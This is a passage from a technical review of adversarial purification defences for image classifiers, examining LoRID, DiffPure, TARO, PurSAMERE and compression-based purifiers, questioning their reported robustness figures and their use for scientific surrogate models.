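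| DiffPure on ImageNet (one round to step 150) | 150 | 79% | 3.6% |
| LoRID on ImageNet (30 rounds to step 5) | 150 | 98% | 13% |

In the paper's example, the long round removes 97% of the perturbation and the ten short rounds remove 34%. The short rounds cause less error on clean data, but the bounds don't show that they also remove less of the perturbation.

The table also suggests an advantage of short rounds that the theorems don't capture. Ten rounds to step 60 have the same effect as one round to step 199 on patterns that vary widely, but they remove far more of those that vary little, so repetition makes the purifier a sharper filter. On CIFAR-10, LoRID should therefore erase faint speckle almost completely while changing common patterns about as much as DiffPure does. It would also erase real detail that resembles speckle. Its standard accuracy of 84.20%, about five points below DiffPure's,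 is consistent with that.

An attacker who knows about the filter can use the patterns that pass through it, which may partly explain why LoRID does so much better in purifier-blind tests than in white-box ones. These percentages are only a rough guide, though, because images don't follow a bell curve.

### Results by type of attack

The paper's main scores come from several attacks and several versions of the purifier:

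| Test | Attack | Rounds × steps | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, smaller classifier | Purifier-blind AutoAttack | 5 × 39 | 90.41% | 88.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, smaller classifier | White-box AutoAttack | 24 × 20 | 84.20% | 59.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, larger classifier | Purifier-blind AutoAttack | 10 × 60 | 85.10% | 70.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, larger classifier | White-box AutoAttack | 20 × 25 | 84.60% | 66.40% |
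| CIFAR-10, 8/255, larger classifier | White-box AutoAttack | 40 × 10 | 86.90% | 59.20% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5, smaller classifier | White-box AutoAttack | 30 × 15 | 85.4% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | White-box PGD with EOT, approximate gradients | 30 × 5 | 73.98% | 56.54% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces with or without glasses), 16/255 | BPDA with EOT | 15 × 100 | 98.91% | 97.80% |

The smaller classifier is WideResNet-28-10 and the larger is WideResNet-70-16. In both the preprint and the AAAI version, a summary table gives the smaller classifier's white-box score as 54.14% instead of 59.14%. The gain reported in the text, 12.26 points over DiffPure's 46.88%, matches only 59.14%, so 54.14% is probably a misprint.

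The 88.39% score came from a purifier set to five rounds of 39 steps, and the 59.14% score from one set to 24 rounds of 20 steps. The paper doesn't report a white-box score for the five-round setting. A laboratory has to pick one setting without knowing what its attacker knows, so it can't count on both scores.

The larger classifier's purifier-blind score is also hard to explain. It is 70.87%, 14 points below standard accuracy, while the smaller classifier's score is only 2 points below. The larger classifier's purifier uses more noise, which ought to make a purifier-blind attack less effective, and the paper does not explain why the gap is larger.

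For CIFAR-10, the team calculated exact gradients through all the rounds using the DiffAttack code, which recomputes steps to save memory. They averaged over 20 purifications and tested 512 images, so the standard error is about 2 points. The paper doesn't report checking whether the recomputed steps matched the originals. This kind of check later exposed faulty gradients in other tests.

A long purifier is also harder to attack well. *LoRID* explains in its appendix that the settings with the highest standard accuracy give lower robust accuracy because they make the diffusion process less complex. This explanation doesn't settle whether the extra rounds remove more of the perturbation or just make useful gradients harder to find. Lee and Kim saw signs that extra rounds make useful gradients harder to find. Against purifiers with three and five rounds, their attack worked better when it followed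 only two and three rounds, respectively. An attack that follows all 24 of LoRID's rounds exactly may therefore not be the strongest one.

This is a bigger concern for the ImageNet result, where the attack used shortened denoising to approximate the gradients. LoRID adds about an eleventh as much noise as DiffPure on ImageNet and, by the bell-curve calculation, removes less of both kinds of perturbation, yet its reported robust accuracy is much higher. Other tests found that ImageNet needs more noise. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) lists robust accuracies for DiffPure of 40.63% at t* = 0.2, 48.24% at 0.3 and 41.67% at 0.4. LoRID may work for a reason the calculation leaves out, or the approximate gradients may have failed over 30 rounds. A test with exact gradients would help settle this.

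The CelebA-HQ score is weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker because it was measured with BPDA. On CIFAR-10, testing with BPDA had overstated GDMP's robustness by about 50 points. The abstract also claims superior robustness on CIFAR-100, but the result tables contain no robust accuracy for that dataset.

### What the baselines measured

*LoRID* presents the 88.39% as an improvement of 23.15 points over the best adversarially trained network, which scored 65.24%. But the attacker in the 88.39% test knew the classifier and not the purifier, whereas the adversarially trained network has no purifier, so an attacker who knows the network knows the whole defence. In the white-box test, LoRID scored 59.14%, about 6 points below the adversarially trained network, and its standard accuracy was also lower. With the larger classifier, LoRID's best white-box score was 66.40%, about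 the same as the 66.60% for adversarial training without extra data, but its standard accuracy was 4 points lower.

The paper also claims that LoRID at 32/255 beats the best earlier defence at 8/255 by 12.8 points. This claim has the same flaw, because it compares LoRID's 78.04%, measured against an attack that doesn't take the purifier into account, with the same 65.24% for the earlier defence.

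The white-box baselines have different problems. The tables are headed AutoAttack, but the scores for earlier purifiers match other attacks in other papers:

| Baseline scores in the LoRID tables | Credited to | Where the same scores appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33.48%, 37.11% and 73.32% | GDMP | Lee and Kim's tests of the purifier by Yoon and colleagues, using PGD with EOT |
| 46.88%, 45.31% and 64.06% | DiffPure | Kang and colleagues' tests using DiffAttack |

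The scores in the first row belong to a different purifier, which Lee and Kim call ADP. ADP's standard accuracies also match those in the LoRID tables. Lee and Kim measured GDMP at 24.06%, so the error makes GDMP look better than it did in their tests.

LoRID ranks lower if AutoAttack scores from Lee and Kim's study are used throughout. Its 59.14% is then below ADP's 59.53%, DiffPure's 63.60% and the 70.47% of Lee and Kim's own eight-round purifier. This comparison is probably unfair to LoRID, because those attacks used approximate gradients and few EOT samples for such noisy defences. When Kassis and colleagues used exact gradients, AutoAttack and DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy by the same amount. Comparing LoRID's 59.14% with DiffPure's 46.88% may therefore be reasonable, provided LoRID's gradients were sound.

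Even so, DiffPure uses a different type of diffusion model from LoRID, so it isn't the best baseline for judging short rounds. Kang and colleagues also attacked a purifier that runs a discrete model like LoRID's for a single round of 100 steps. The LoRID tables omit this purifier, which had 54.69% robust accuracy and 87.50% standard accuracy with the smaller classifier. LoRID's robust accuracy is 4.5 points higher, and its standard accuracy is 3.3 points lower. The 4.5-point lead is weak evidence that repetition helps, because its standard error would be about 3 points if each test used a separate set of 512 images.

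The results for the larger classifier are mixed. The single-round purifier kept 59.38% accuracy under attack, with a standard accuracy of 91.21%. LoRID scored 7 points higher under attack with 20 rounds but about the same with 40, and its standard accuracy was at least 4 points lower in both cases. L2 attacks on the smaller classifier give better evidence for short rounds. LoRID kept 77.9% accuracy under these attacks, against 67.97% for a single round of 75 steps, though its standard accuracy was again lower, by about 5 points.

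Lee and Kim attacked their repeated-round purifier through approximate versions of it and reported the lowest accuracy they found, 55.82%. The Los Alamos team incorrectly said that the attackers in that study didn't know about the repeated rounds, and so questioned whether the rounds help against a white-box attacker. The LoRID paper includes Lee and Kim's purifier in its ImageNet table, at 42.15%, but not in its CIFAR-10 tables.

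On ImageNet, the 44.39% listed for DiffPure comes from the original 2022 tests, which used inaccurate gradients and a different classifier from the one named in the AAAI table. Kang and colleagues had already reduced that figure to 31.25%. The comparison with Lee and Kim's 42.15% is more like-for-like, since both tests used PGD with EOT and approximate gradients. LoRID leads by 14 points, but that lead depends on the approximation working equally well for both methods.

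### No independent retest

No independent retest of LoRID appears to have been published. Two later papers, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) and *Divide and Conquer*, only repeat LoRID's own figures. Both give 59.14% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and leave the PGD column blank. The AutoAttack score is the lowest among the purifiers they list for the smaller classifier, though most of the other scores come from approximate gradients.

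The missing PGD score matters because several studies cited in *AMRM-Pure* (2026) found that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. LoRID's results also don't include worst-of-N or majority-vote accuracy. Worst-of-ten scoring sharply lowered DiffPure's result in the test by Kassis and colleagues. It could do the same to LoRID's, because LoRID adds fresh noise in every round and every denoising step.

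Retesting would take a lot of computation, because each gradient passes through 480 runs of the denoising network. The Los Alamos team had several nodes of a supercomputer for several weeks. They also wrote in their preprint that the code was still awaiting approval for release.

Later purifiers don't all use many short rounds. *NADD* (2026) uses a single round with amplified noise and reports better CIFAR-10 results than other diffusion purifiers while using much less computation, although it still does worse than adversarial training under PGD.

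### The laboratory's announcement

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced LoRID in March 2025 in *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks*. The announcement opens with the contributions neural networks make to many scientific fields and the danger that attacks will derail their predictions. The tests behind the announcement used only photographs of everyday objects, animals and faces. They all measured whether a classifier chose the right label, and none involved a physics surrogate, a numerical output or a scientific instrument.

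The announcement also quotes Vu as saying that the team can now purify data before using it to train large general-purpose models, ensuring their safety and integrity. The paper doesn't test this. Its experiments clean inputs to classifiers that have already been trained, where the attacker makes a small change to each input. Someone who tampers with training data can also change labels, or add a conspicuous mark that the model learns to associate with a particular answer. A purifier designed to remove faint perturbations can't correct a label and may leave a large mark in place. It also needs clean data for its own training, and purifying a training set would alter every genuine example in it.

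Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement contains two inaccurate statements about the tests. The first is that LoRID outperformed other methods in every test. The paper's table puts it below adversarial training in the white-box test with the smaller classifier. The second is that black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs. In the paper, they know the classifier completely but not the purifier, so the tests were harder in this respect than the announcement described. The preprint calls these attacks "black-box", but the AAAI version calls them "grey-box".

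The low-rank step may suit physical fields better than photographs. One of the reactor surrogates builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns with an average error of about 1.5%, so such fields must have a simple structure. A Tucker step could remove an isolated spike from one of them with little damage to the rest of the field.

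## What purification does to an image

Diffusion purifiers leave an attacked image further from the original than it was before, although the word "purification" suggests that they remove the perturbation and restore the original. Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei report this result in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They attribute the protection to the purifier's randomness, which hides the best attack, and to its denoiser, which shrinks the differences between similar images.

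### Distance from the original

Yuezhang and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, purified them with 100 steps of noising and denoising, and measured the L2 distance to the clean image along the way. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack moved the average image 1.08 from the original. The added noise increased this distance to 8.98, and denoising reduced it to 3.65. Purification therefore raised the typical error in a single pixel value from about 5/255 to about 17/255. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

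Other versions had the same effect. Deterministic denoising left images at a distance of 2.81 from the originals, and a version that skips the initial noise left them at 3.08. On ImageNet at 4/255, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

The attack itself has little to do with this. Images with random noise of the same size ended up 3.60 from their originals, almost the same as attacked ones. Purification brings an image closer only if the perturbation is much larger. Random noise of up to 32/255 per value gave a slight improvement, from 4.02 to 3.82, and noise of up to 128/255 gave a clear one, from 16.1 to 9.3. (One of the paper's tables labels the first of these 16/255, but the measured distance matches 32/255.)

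Purification made the attacked images as a group more like the clean ones, as DiffPure's first theorem predicts. Yuezhang and Wei measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features a neural network extracts from two image collections. But FID was a poor predictor of robustness. In the version without initial noise, going from 20 to 150 denoising steps worsened FID from 0.150 to 0.201, while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0% in a test that held the purifier's random numbers fixed.

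### Holding the randomness fixed

A diffusion purifier draws new random numbers in every step. If the attack and the test use the same draws, the purifier becomes an ordinary fixed function, and the attacker can aim at exactly the version that will process the image. Yuezhang and Wei arranged this by setting the random seeds:

| Test | New noise each time | New noise, attack averaged with EOT | Same noise in attack and test |
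| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, PGD | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, BPDA | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Standard accuracy hardly changed. The ImageNet robustness scores are probably too high, because full gradients were too computationally demanding and the evaluation used BPDA, which only approximates them. The evaluation also used only 200 ImageNet images, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

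The 48-point drop on CIFAR-10 overstates the role of randomness, because the first attack was weak. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked a similar purifier and measured robust accuracy of 60.25% when the attack used one purification per step and 47.27% when it averaged over ten. Robust accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew all the random draws, according to Yuezhang and Wei's account of that study. Of the original 60 points, roughly 13 came from poor averaging and 30 from the attacker not knowing the noise, while 17 remained even when the attacker knew every random draw.

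Liu and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker knew only part of the purifier's noise. A purifier with deterministic denoising, which uses only the initial noise, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A purifier with random denoising kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew both the initial noise and the denoising noise. If the initial noise worked by masking the perturbation, knowing it should not have helped the attacker so much.

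Yuezhang and Wei explain the effect of randomness geometrically. All perturbations of a given length form a sphere around the image. Those that fool the classifier form a cap centred on the best attack direction, so a perturbation succeeds if it points close enough to that direction. They checked this on a classifier without a purifier by gradually turning random perturbations towards the best attack. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the turn.

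With a random purifier, the cap's position changes with each draw of noise. Attacks built for two different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. An EOT attack had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the best attack for a given draw. Both values are well above the 0.02 typical of random directions in 3,072 dimensions, so the caps have something in common. But in a linear predictor, an attack with a cosine of 0.17 moves the output only 17% as far as the best attack of the same length.

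Yuezhang and Wei count only the 23.7% as genuine robustness and call the rest gradient masking. That seems too strict. An attacker who can't know the noise can do no better than attack the average over all draws, so some of the difficulty is real and not a flaw in the test. But this protection depends on the noise staying secret. Scientists often fix random seeds so that others can reproduce their results, and a laboratory that did this with its purifier would lose the protection against anyone who learned the seed.

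### Shrinking the neighbourhood

Yuezhang and Wei held the noise fixed and purified many slightly different versions of the same image to see what purification does without randomness. The inputs lay about 1.00 from their common centre, and the outputs only 0.24 from theirs. When they instead purified one image with many different draws of noise, the outputs spread out to 3.28 from their centre.

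The purifier moves the whole neighbourhood of an image to a new place, which depends mostly on the noise, and shrinks it to about a quarter of its size. The paper calls this shrinking compression. The new neighbourhood is centred on the purified version of the clean image. A classifier therefore receives a somewhat different picture with a much smaller perturbation, and if it can still recognise that picture, it will usually get the label right.

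The compression rate measures the effect. It is the distance between the purified perturbed image and the purified clean image, divided by the size of the perturbation, with the same noise in both runs. A lower rate means more shrinking. Yuezhang and Wei estimated it with small random perturbations and compared it with robust accuracy under fixed noise:

| Compression rate | Robust accuracy | Version of the purifier | Steps |
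| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.177 | 43.0% | No initial noise | 150 |
| 0.195 | 34.9% | No initial noise | 100 |
| 0.201 | 35.3% | Random denoising | 150 |
| 0.231 | 23.7% | Random denoising | 100 |
| 0.241 | 15.6% | Deterministic denoising | 150 |
| 0.248 | 18.5% | No initial noise | 50 |
| 0.281 | 10.9% | Deterministic denoising | 100 |
| 0.299 | 8.6% | Random denoising | 50 |
| 0.355 | 3.5% | No initial noise | 20 |
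| 0.364 | 2.2% | Deterministic denoising | 50 |
| 0.420 | 1.0% | Random denoising | 20 |
| 0.499 | 0.4% | Deterministic denoising | 20 |

Purifiers with nearly the same rate have nearly the same robust accuracy. For example, robust accuracy is 35.3% at a rate of 0.201 and 34.9% at 0.195. All the results lie close to a single S-shaped curve, whose shape is determined by the classifier. A rate of 0.231 shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to about 1.8/255, so robust accuracy should roughly equal the share of images that the unprotected classifier still classifies correctly under perturbations of 1.8/255.

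Predictions made this way were 26.0% for random denoising (23.7% measured), 10.6% for deterministic denoising (10.9% measured) and 40.9% for the version without initial noise (34.9% measured). The last prediction is six points too high, possibly because random perturbations shrink more than those an attacker would choose. For ImageNet, the method predicts 42.2% for the standard purifier but 0.5% for a fast one with 20 steps. Yuezhang and Wei did not test these two predictions. Testing them would be a good check because designers often speed up purifiers by cutting steps.

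The noising step shrinks differences between images by at most 10%, so the denoiser does nearly all the shrinking. In the paper's analysis of bell-curve data, rare patterns shrink far more than common ones, as in the earlier calculation for DiffPure. Because common patterns shrink less, an attacker may be able to use them to steer the purifier, which Kassis and colleagues claim is possible.

### Maps of a purifier's response

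Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, looked at purifiers one pixel at a time. They made their maps as follows:

1. Purify an image ten times and average the results to get a baseline.
2. Randomly add or subtract 16/255 at every pixel value, purify the result ten times and average again. Do this for five different random patterns.
3. Subtract the baseline from each of the five averages to get five responses at every location.
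4. Label the location "purified" if all five responses are within 2/255 of zero. Label it "smooth" if all five are larger than that and have the same sign, even though the input went up in some patterns and down in others. Label everything else "sensitive".

A location is purified if the change to the input disappears from the output, and smooth if the output moves in the same direction whichever way the input moved. The maps contained more smooth locations than purified ones, so the team concluded that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it into a consistent direction. They compared the two types by eye on example maps and gave no pixel counts.

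The method may not be able to support that conclusion for diffusion purifiers. The ImageNet distances in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* suggest that a purified pixel value varies by roughly 10/255 from run to run. An average of ten runs would still vary by about 3/255, which is above the 2/255 threshold. Even if a purifier erased every perturbation, the method would label only about 1% of typical locations "purified". It would label about 13% "smooth", because all five responses share a baseline and any error in it shifts them in the same direction. Averaging more runs would fix this. The problem doesn't affect deterministic purifiers such as JPEG.

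The same study has firmer evidence that diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images, while simple filters and JPEG leave them nearly unchanged. This agrees with the distance measurements and explains why BPDA, which assumes that a purifier's output equals its input, works poorly against diffusion.

Different purifiers also fail to remove similar perturbations. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built attacks against a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on other purifiers at a perturbation size of 4/255. After DiffPure had processed these images, the classifier got 63.6% of them wrong, compared with 6.0% for attacks built without accounting for purification. Keeping a purifier's details secret therefore gives a laboratory little protection if an attacker can practise on a similar one.

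### Purifying by image compression

An image compressor stores a picture with less information and then rebuilds it, which can remove a faint perturbation along with fine detail. Most compressors are deterministic, so randomness can't explain any robustness they provide. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several compressors on ImageNet and concluded that those with realistic reconstructions are much harder to break.

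Realism here means that rebuilt images look like natural photographs, whether or not they match the original. A realistic compressor that has discarded the texture of a tree's leaves invents a plausible new texture. CRDR and MRIC, two learned compressors, have a setting that controls this. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of the Hyperprior compressor, and ELIC and JPEG have no realistic version in the test. These are the results for a ResNet-50 classifier at 4/255:

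| Compressor | Realism | Standard accuracy | Purifier-blind attack | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | Low | 70.30% | 65.68% | 5.19% |
| ELIC | Low | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.73% | 48.76% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | High | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% |
| CRDR | Low | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% |
| CRDR | High | 61.72% | 59.80% | 34.50% |
| MRIC | Low | 52.80% | 51.04% | 26.68% |
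| MRIC | High | 63.06% | 59.28% | 39.00% |

JPEG did best against the attack that ignored the purifier and nearly worst against the strongest attack. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) found a similar ranking using attacks that ignored the compressor. JPEG 2000 removed perturbations best in almost every case, and the study's own learned compressors were among the weakest. The results in *Keep It Real* suggest that this ranking could reverse if the attacker knew about the compressor.

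Räber and colleagues tested in several ways whether misleading gradients explained the advantage of realism. They first raised the attack's budget to 16/255 and its length to 400 steps, which should break any defence if the gradients are useful. Accuracy with realistic CRDR fell to 1.30%, but with Hyperprior it stayed at 77.84%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers made almost no difference, so the real gradient contained no useful information. When they trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 0.98%.

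Using the imitation's gradients weakened the attack on realistic CRDR at 4/255, where accuracy was 47.62%, compared with 35.88% using the real gradients. The researchers also measured how rough the loss is around an image, since a rough loss makes gradients less reliable. The loss was about six times as rough with CRDR as with the classifier alone, but slightly less rough at high realism (0.316) than at low (0.334). Realism therefore doesn't seem to work by making gradients less reliable, though CRDR does this somewhat at either setting. At 16/255, the imitation's gradients produced the stronger attack, and the researchers acknowledge some gradient masking.

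The scores in the table come mostly from short attacks, and longer attacks lowered accuracy a lot. On 5,000 images at 4/255, the accuracy of realistic CRDR fell from 36.10% after ten attack steps to 19.22% after 400. The low-realism version fell from 16.24% to 7.68%. Realism still more than doubled accuracy under attack, but some of that gain reflects better recognition of clean images, where the realistic version scored 62% and the low-realism version 46%.

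Repeated compression is a clearer example of false robustness. With fifty rounds of JPEG and a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 67.92% when the attack accounted for all fifty rounds but 7.10% when it accounted for only one. This strengthens the case for retesting LoRID with attacks that account for only a few of its rounds.

Compression can also make a network easier to fool if the attacker alters the image after it has been compressed. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) used a one-step attack that reduced accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and to 8.5% on images already compressed with JPEG. They argue that losing detail leaves an image closer to the boundary between classes. Their formal bound doesn't establish this, because their derivation gives a minimum distance to the boundary and they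 state it as a maximum, so only the experiments support the claim.

### Restoration, randomness or compression

At the usual budgets, the distance measurements rule out literal restoration. Räber and colleagues explain the value of realism with a weaker version of the idea, in which a purifier returns the input to the range of natural images, where the classifier works well. This seems to conflict with the finding that FID doesn't track robustness, but Yuezhang and Wei say that a good purifier must meet two conditions: the classifier must recognise purified clean images, and the purifier must shrink perturbations strongly. Realism clearly helps with the first. Nobody has measured the compression rates of CRDR or MRIC, so it isn't known whether realism also helps with the second.

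Randomness accounts for a large part of the scores of diffusion purifiers, but the compressors achieve some robustness without it. Shrinking is the best-supported explanation for this remaining robustness, because it predicts robust accuracy to within a few points from measurements that involve no attack on the purifier. However, the evidence for those predictions comes from one classifier on CIFAR-10.

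If a purifier protects a classifier by shrinking perturbations, it should add little to a classifier that already tolerates small ones, and the detail it removes could reduce accuracy. In *Keep It Real*, placing CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained networks lowered the robust accuracy of every one by 4 to 6 points at 4/255.

### When the output is a measurement

The errors a purifier leaves behind matter more for a numerical predictor than for a classifier, as the linear example showed. The purified CIFAR-10 images had a typical error of 17/255 per value, or 6.6% of the full range. The reactor surrogates predict whole flow fields with an average error of about 1.5%. Physical fields are often smoother than photographs, so a purifier trained on them might change them less, but even a much smaller change could exceed the surrogate's own error.

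Averaging many purifications would help only partly. The CIFAR-10 distances imply that the average would still be roughly 1.5 from the original, further than the attacked image was. Retraining the predictor on purified inputs could correct for some of the remaining difference, but purifiers appeal largely because they avoid retraining.

Shrinking can also weaken real signals. Suppose a reactor wall develops a hot spot 2 degrees above its surroundings, in a pattern that was rare in the training data. A purifier with a compression rate of 0.25 for that pattern would reduce the difference to half a degree. The more strongly a purifier suppresses rare perturbations, the more it suppresses rare signals like this one. Realistic reconstruction can also invent features, such as an eddy in a flow field that looks plausible but gives the wrong drag or heat transfer.

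Räber and colleagues cite a proof that realism trades off against closeness to the original. They found that more realism always helped for photographs. Closeness to the original matters more for a measurement, so the best purifier for a classifier may be a poor choice for a physics surrogate. A laboratory can check this without running an attack by purifying clean validation inputs and recording how far the predictions move. It can then add small, physically real changes to those inputs and see whether the predictions still change by the right amount. MRI reconstruction allows a direct test because its output is a field of numerical values.

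## TARO and other purifiers that optimise the input or rebuild masked parts

DiffPure and LoRID give the classifier a random reconstruction of the input. Another family of purifiers keeps the input and adjusts it in small steps until a model of clean data rates it as more plausible. In general, these purifiers minimise

(distance from the received input) + λ · (implausibility as clean data),

where λ sets the balance. The first term limits how far the purifier can move the input, which is attractive for a sensor reading. Some purifiers replace it with a fixed limit on the total change, and some drop it and just take few steps. PixelDefend and the energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues were early members of the family.

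Three purifiers from 2026 measure an image's plausibility in different ways. TARO compares denoised versions of the image at several noise levels, PurSAMERE measures how much the image changes when noise is added and removed, and AMRM-Pure hides parts of the image and predicts them. The only published tests appear to be by the purifiers' own designers, and all used image classifiers.

### How TARO uses several noise levels

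Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, try to ease DiffPure's trade-off between removing the perturbation and keeping detail by denoising from both a low and a high noise level in every round:

1. Add a little noise to the current image and denoise it in one network call. This gives a fine estimate, u_f.
2. Add more noise to the same image and denoise that. This gives a coarse estimate, u_c.
3. Set a target of u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).
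4. Move the image part of the way towards the target, then repeat with a new pair of noise levels.

The basic version has no term for distance from the input. The main CIFAR-10 tests used 20 rounds and γ = 1.4, so the target was 1.4u_f − 0.4u_c, which lies beyond the fine estimate. A variant, TARO-3, adds a third noise level between the other two.

In the bell-curve example, the two noise levels in the first round are about 0.25 and 0.71. The fine denoiser alone would keep 94% of a pattern that varies widely in clean data (standard deviation 1) and 14% of one that varies little (0.1). TARO's target keeps 105% of the first and 19% of the second. It restores common detail that denoising would have weakened, but leaves slightly more speckle. This is consistent with TARO's high standard accuracy of 93.41%, against 94.78% for the classifier alone. However, TARO would also keep and slightly enlarge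 a perturbation made of common patterns.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on γ. In a separate test at 8/255, it was 73.56% with γ = 0.5, 87.04% with γ = 1.5 and 55.79% with γ = 3.

TARO takes fairly little compute. Five rounds took 1.38 seconds for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images on one A100 processor, so twenty rounds should take about 0.04 seconds per image. The main tests purified each image 20 times, which raises this to nearly a second per image.

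### Attacking a purifier that contains an optimiser

Many of these purifiers calculate a gradient at every step to decide how to change the image. An attacker then needs the gradient of that gradient. The test that inflated MimicDiffusion's score omitted this second gradient.

Wesego and Rooshenas found the same fault in the tests of CLIPure, which optimises an image using CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In those tests, its two versions had robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the missing gradients restored, both scored 0.0%.

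The main test of TARO used PGD with 20 steps and 20 EOT samples on 512 images per trial. It approximated the gradient through all the purification rounds with a one-step gradient instead of computing it in full. In this test, TARO with two noise levels had a robust accuracy of 88.27%. On 128 images, AutoAttack with gradients through every round reduced this to 71.09%, a fall far larger than the standard error of 4 points. Score-Opt, an older purifier that uses one noise level at a time, scored 74.22% in the same AutoAttack test. The difference is four images, so this test gives no sign that several noise levels are better than one.

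Another result suggests that the main attack was weak. Under the one-step approximation, TARO scored 69.21% at an L2 budget of 0.5, 19 points below its score at 8/255, while every other purifier tested at both budgets scored higher at the L2 budget. An L2 change of 0.5 fits easily within 8/255 per value if it is spread evenly, so the 8/255 attack could have used many perturbations of that size. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the result to L2 perturbations being smoother and harder for the coarse denoiser to correct, but the 8/255 attack may also have missed perturbations that would have worked.

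They raised the L2 score to 88.99% by adding a penalty when the two estimates disagree. The gain is large for such a small change, but it too was measured with the approximate attack.

Even 71.09% may be too high, because AutoAttack is often weaker than PGD against random purifiers, and TARO draws fresh noise in every round. *ADBM* tested a purifier it lists as "Diff+ScoreOpt", apparently a version of Score-Opt, using 200 PGD steps, 20 EOT samples and full gradients. That purifier kept only 13.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The TARO paper lists 68.86% and 70.20% for two versions of Score-Opt with the same type of classifier. Nobody has published a test of TARO under the stronger attack used in *ADBM*.

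### Smooth perturbations

Kassis and colleagues showed that smooth perturbations defeat diffusion purifiers almost completely. Wesego and Rooshenas repeated that attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and 20 EOT samples. DiffPure and a one-step denoiser scored 0.0%, while a hybrid called TARO-2-AA scored 90.10%.

The "AA" part comes from AAOpt, an earlier purifier described in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2025). AAOpt combines a diffusion model of clean images with a second model of adversarial perturbations. It searches for an image that is plausible as a photograph and differs from the input in a way that resembles an attack. Training the second model requires attacked images, which DiffPure does not need.

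AAOpt alone scored 85.41% in the smooth-perturbation test, so it achieved most of the hybrid's protection without TARO's several noise levels. The test didn't include plain TARO.

It also used only 64 images in each of three trials. The standard error for one trial is about 6 points for a score near 50% and 4 points for a score near 90%. If the trials used different images, their average has a standard error of about 2 points at 90%, and the hybrid's 4.7-point lead over AAOpt is weak evidence. The hybrid's 90-point lead over DiffPure is too large to be sampling error. But Wesego and Rooshenas don't say whether this attack computed its gradient through every round of the purifier or used the one-step approximation, and a poor gradient could produce a gap of that size.

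The hybrid held up under the ordinary attack with full gradients, scoring 87.50% on 128 images, while AAOpt scored 85.54%. The obvious next test would be a smooth attack with full gradients on more images, particularly for anyone hoping to purify temperature or pressure fields.

The evidence for plain TARO is better for random noise. On images with added Gaussian noise, it raised a classifier's accuracy from 45.6% to 92.0%. The noise wasn't tuned against the purifier, so this result doesn't depend on computing gradients through the purifier correctly.

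### PurSAMERE's search for a flat minimum

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, wanted a purifier whose protection doesn't depend on secret random numbers. It looks near the input for the image with the lowest expected reconstruction error:

R(x) = (1/σ²) · E‖x − D(x + σz)‖².

Here z is random noise, σ is its strength and D is a denoiser. We add noise to x, denoise the result, measure its squared distance from x, and average over many draws of noise. An image that fits the training data should come back nearly unchanged.

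For small σ and n input values, the paper shows that

R(x) ≈ n + σ²(‖s‖² + 2 tr ∇s),

where s is the score, the gradient of the log-probability. The ‖s‖² term is zero wherever the probability is level, which includes valleys and saddle points as well as peaks. The trace term adds up the curvature in every direction and is negative at a peak, so it steers the search towards peaks.

Errors in a learned score can create narrow dips in R that don't correspond to any real peak. PurSAMERE therefore looks for a flat minimum, where R stays low even at the worst nearby point. In each step it moves uphill by an L2 distance of 1.5, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to move the original image downhill. A narrow dip has steep sides within that distance, so the search no longer favours it.

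Peaks are not ideal targets, however. In a bell curve over thousands of independent values, the peak is the average image, and real samples almost never fall near it. PurSAMERE limits the damage by keeping the purified image within a fixed L2 distance of the input. The results show the cost of a wider search:

| Search radius (L2) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
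| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

These scores are for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. With 200 steps on 1,000 images, robust accuracy at radius 3 was 67.9%. A radius of 3 allows an average change of about 14/255 per value, which is too loose a limit to preserve a precise measurement.

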